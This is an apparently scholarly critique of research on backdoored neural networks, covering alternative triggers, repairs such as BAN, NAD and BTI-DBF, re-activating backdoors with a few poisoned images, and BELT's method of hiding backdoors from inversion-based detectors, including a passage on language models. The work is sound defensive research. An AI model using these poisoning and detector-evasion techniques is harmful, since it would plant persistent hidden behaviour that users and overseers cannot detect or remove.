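The paper claims to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but it gives an informal argument and no theorem. Its robustness assumption guarantees only that near-copies of the planted trigger work. It is plausible that very different patterns also work, but this depends on how the network compresses images, and the paper doesn't derive it. The paper also defines the backdoor region as all features that the head assigns to the target class. Every classifier has such a region for every class, so a pattern can reach it without using a backdoor.

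### Alternative triggers on repaired models

To find alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues search for an altered image x′ that maximises

−ℓ(t, f(x′)) + β · (g(x′) · d)

where t is the target class and ℓ the classification loss. The first term rewards the prediction t and the second rewards movement along d. The main experiments use β = 1 and let each colour value change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its range. Every image gets its own pattern.

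They tested this guided attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with two networks and four backdoors: BadNets, Blended, WaNet and IAD. Before repair, alternative triggers worked on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images. They then repaired ResNet-18 models with BAN, which fine-tunes a model with noise applied to its neurons, and with neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains a model to match a teacher model's internal attention maps.

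| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAD | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The planted triggers also scored about 10% on clean models, so a figure near 10% means the trigger has almost no effect. The NAD test gave the defender an advantage because the teacher was a clean model trained on the unpoisoned dataset, and anyone who had such a model could use it instead of repairing the suspect one.

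Unlearning the planted trigger had a similar result. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned the models for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images contained the planted trigger but kept their correct labels. The planted trigger's success rate fell to about chance for every attack except IAD. Alternative triggers found before the unlearning often still worked, and a new search on the unlearned model again found strong ones.

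Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the patterns used for training still worked afterwards on 97.70% of images for BadNets, 99.28% for WaNet and 95.73% for Blended. For IAD they worked on 17.76%, but new patterns with the larger limit of 32/255 worked on 73.75%. The researchers conclude that after one alternative trigger is suppressed, an attacker can still use the rest of the region.

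That conclusion doesn't follow for BadNets, WaNet and Blended, because the training failed to suppress even the patterns it used. Each pattern was made for a single image, so the model may have had little to generalise from. Abad and colleagues also don't report separate figures for the planted trigger after this training, which are what a defender who has inverted an approximate trigger would most want to know.

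### Would a clean model respond the same way?

Small input changes can mislead clean models too. Alternative triggers that work on a repaired model are therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if they succeed more often than the same attack does on a model that was never poisoned.

Abad and colleagues also ran an ordinary targeted attack, which drops the direction term and rewards only the prediction t. At the limit of 32/255 on ResNet-18, it equalled or beat the guided attack for all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, for example, it succeeded on 99.89% of images and the guided attack on 99.78%. Abad and colleagues infer that the backdoor region is large enough for both attacks to reach, but the same result would appear if the limit were loose enough for an attack to reach any class.

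In these WaNet models, the planted warp worked on only 60.29% of CIFAR-10 images, while the alternative triggers worked on all of them. The alternative triggers may activate the backdoor more strongly than the warp does, or they may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor.

The researchers did train clean models, but tested them only with the planted triggers. Three comparisons are missing:

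- the guided and ordinary attacks on clean models
- the same attacks on clean models after BAN or NAD, since a repair can itself change how easily small perturbations fool a model
- attacks on the backdoored models that aim at classes other than the target, which would need no new training

The perturbation limit used for the models repaired with BAN and NAD is also unclear, because the main text gives 32/255 and the appendix gives a default of 8/255. Success rates of 74% to 87% would be much stronger evidence at the smaller limit.

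Abad and colleagues rely on the direction d to tell backdoor triggers from ordinary adversarial changes. The guided attack moves features further along d than the ordinary attack does, which is what its objective rewards. But Yu (2026) found in *InstantForget* that a trigger moves the features in nearly the same direction that the head uses to recognise the target class, so movement in that direction can come from ordinary features of that class.

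A variant of the three-feature model shows the problem. Suppose the planted trigger raises the benign feature a2 by 1 and the backdoor unit a3 by 1.3. The backdoor direction is then about (0, 0.61, 0.79), and the trigger moves an image 1.64 along it. An adversarial change that raises a2 by 3 and leaves a3 unchanged moves the image 1.83 along the same direction, so it would look more like the backdoor than the trigger does.

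Yu also estimated the direction from real triggered images and tested whether removing it stops the trigger. This mostly worked for BadNets, but the attack success rate was still 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for an attack that overlays faint stripes. Projecting out the direction can lower the target's logit too little to change the prediction, so a defender can find the direction and still fail to disable the backdoor.

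In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran the kind of control that Abad and colleagues lack. They kept the planted trigger and added one universal perturbation to it, changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The table gives the success rate on clean models and on repaired ones, averaged over seven attacks and six repairs, which did not include BTI-DBF.

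| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

The repaired models were more vulnerable in every case, which suggests that part of the backdoor survived. But on CIFAR-10 most of the attack's success did not depend on a backdoor, even though the limit was less than half of 32/255. Some of the repairs had also failed to stop the planted trigger. Without the two weakest, Neural Cleanse and NAD, the attack's average success rate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is still 92.18%, so those two repairs don't explain the gap.

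Zhu, Liang and Wu also identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images before and after repair. The resulting score is 1 for the original backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. It stayed high for many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero, particularly those repaired with FST, which reinitialises the classification head. This is more direct evidence of a surviving backdoor than a successful adversarial attack is, because the score uses a clean model as a reference point.

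### Backdoors that return after repair

Another test for a surviving backdoor is how quickly the model can relearn it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied this test to five repairs, including BTI-DBF (U). They fine-tuned each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one was poisoned for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image.

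They applied the same treatment to clean models and to models that had unlearned the exact planted trigger. The table shows the ASR on ResNet-18 at an original poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | BTI-DBF (U), before retuning | BTI-DBF (U), after retuning | Exact unlearning, after retuning | Clean model, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.08% | 100% | 1.08% | 0.20% |
| Blended | 0.00% | 99.80% | 4.93% | 8.12% |
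| SSBA | 2.46% | 68.57% | 2.47% | 1.26% |
| Label-consistent | 2.64% | 99.97% | 0.41% | 1.33% |

A single poisoned image brought back the Blended backdoor after BTI-DBF had reduced its ASR to zero. Clean models learned almost nothing from the same data, so the repaired models must have kept something from the original poisoning. The other four repairs, none of which inverts a trigger, were about as fragile. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 10 to 35 poisoned images, the ASR after BTI-DBF (U) returned to 38–77%.

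The test works only with very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images would also raise a clean model's ASR considerably. The attacker must also get poisoned images into later training, which could happen when someone adapts the repaired model to a new task.

Exact unlearning held up well here, although Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers survive it. The results are compatible because Min and colleagues try to bring back the same trigger that the model was just trained to ignore. A low ASR may therefore reflect resistance to that pattern instead of the absence of a backdoor. For Blended, the unlearned model was even harder to retrain than the clean one.

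Mixing weights is another way to gauge how far a repair has moved the model. Min and colleagues averaged each repaired model's weights with those of the original backdoored model, in varying proportions. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model supplied somewhat more than half of the mix. After exact unlearning, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%.

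They conclude that BTI-DBF's triggers are too inaccurate for a lasting repair. But their own remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), uses the same inverted triggers. At each step, PAM shifts the weights slightly back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. This pushes the repaired model further from the backdoored one. After retuning, the ASR for the four attacks was between 2.69% and 8.31%, with a BA of about 92%. An inexact trigger can therefore support a lasting repair against these attacks, and how the defender trains on it seems to matter as much as its accuracy.

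In their 2026 work on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues point out that PAM also inherits BTI-DBF's difficulty with attacks that mix benign and backdoor features. They repeated the retuning test on BTI-DBF and two other repairs, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted retuning.

Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes revive a backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to perturb triggered images so that the repaired model would respond as the retuned one did. The first version also fooled clean models, so it was partly an ordinary adversarial attack. The researchers then penalised perturbations that misled a model repaired by exact unlearning. The new version raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models or on images without the planted trigger,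 which is good evidence that part of the original backdoor remained.

Recent work on language models shows the same pattern. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a repair that removes suspicious directions from a small add-on to the model reduced the ASR to zero. But one epoch on five poisoned examples restored it to 100%, while the original model and a harmlessly trained add-on stayed at 0%. The effect of removing directions lasted longer in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). There, the backdoor returned much more slowly than in pruned models, which regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples.

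### When is an approximate trigger enough?

Abad and colleagues conclude that alternative triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, because finding any one is enough, but harder to repair, because training has to change the model's response to patterns inversion never found.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define functional recovery as finding any trigger whose ASR is at least a chosen threshold τ. This is easier than exact recovery, which requires finding the planted trigger itself. The definition doesn't specify what must happen when a model unlearns the recovered trigger, so functional recovery doesn't guarantee that unlearning will repair the model.

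Even functional recovery can be hard. Hwang and Seok consider a defender who knows a list of H possible models but can only query the suspect model and see its predicted class. They construct two such lists where every candidate trigger has the same ASR on the corresponding models. With 48 models, the defender needs at most 5 queries for the first list and up to 15 for the second. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of H for the first list and in proportion to H for the second.

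The gap comes from what the defender learns when a candidate fails. In the easy list, each wrong class the model returns can halve the remaining possibilities. In the hard list, it may rule out only one possibility. If the defender sees only whether the target class appeared, both lists need 47 queries. Hwang and Seok confirmed the label-query numbers with trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The bounds don't apply to BTI-DBF, which has access to the model's weights, but they show that a trigger's effectiveness doesn't determine how hard it is to find a working trigger.

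An attacker can also make approximate triggers less useful. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds two kinds of images to the training set. Some carry the whole trigger and the target label, as usual. Others carry the trigger with a random 20% masked and keep their correct labels. The model learns to respond to the complete trigger and ignore near-copies.

On CIFAR-10, this left the BadNets attack with a success rate of 99.98%. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the model, and the patterns it recovered for the target class resembled those from a clean model. Qiu and colleagues also tested MOTH, a repair that trains the model on inverted triggers to make its classes harder to confuse.

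| Attack | ASR after MOTH, ordinary version | ASR after MOTH, with BELT |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 32.47% | 98.62% |
| Blended | 33.74% | 96.43% |
| IAD | 9.78% | 92.46% |

An approximate trigger therefore helps most when the backdoor responds to a wide range of patterns, as ordinary backdoors do. If the backdoor responds to a narrower range, the search may return only class features.

BELT narrows the response only modestly, despite a large rise in Qiu and colleagues' exclusivity score. The score, which is higher when the trigger tolerates less change, rose from 0% to 84.55% for BadNets, but the largest change the trigger could tolerate fell only from 7.76 to 6.68 in Euclidean distance. The score rose so much because its formula raises a ratio of distances to a high power. The trigger also still worked on 90.54% of images under random noise strong enough to reduce the BA from 94.85% to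 69.79%. Many alternative triggers must therefore remain, even though Neural Cleanse did not find them. Qiu and colleagues did not test BTI-DBF, which searches for changes in the features instead of a small patch and might have found some of these triggers.
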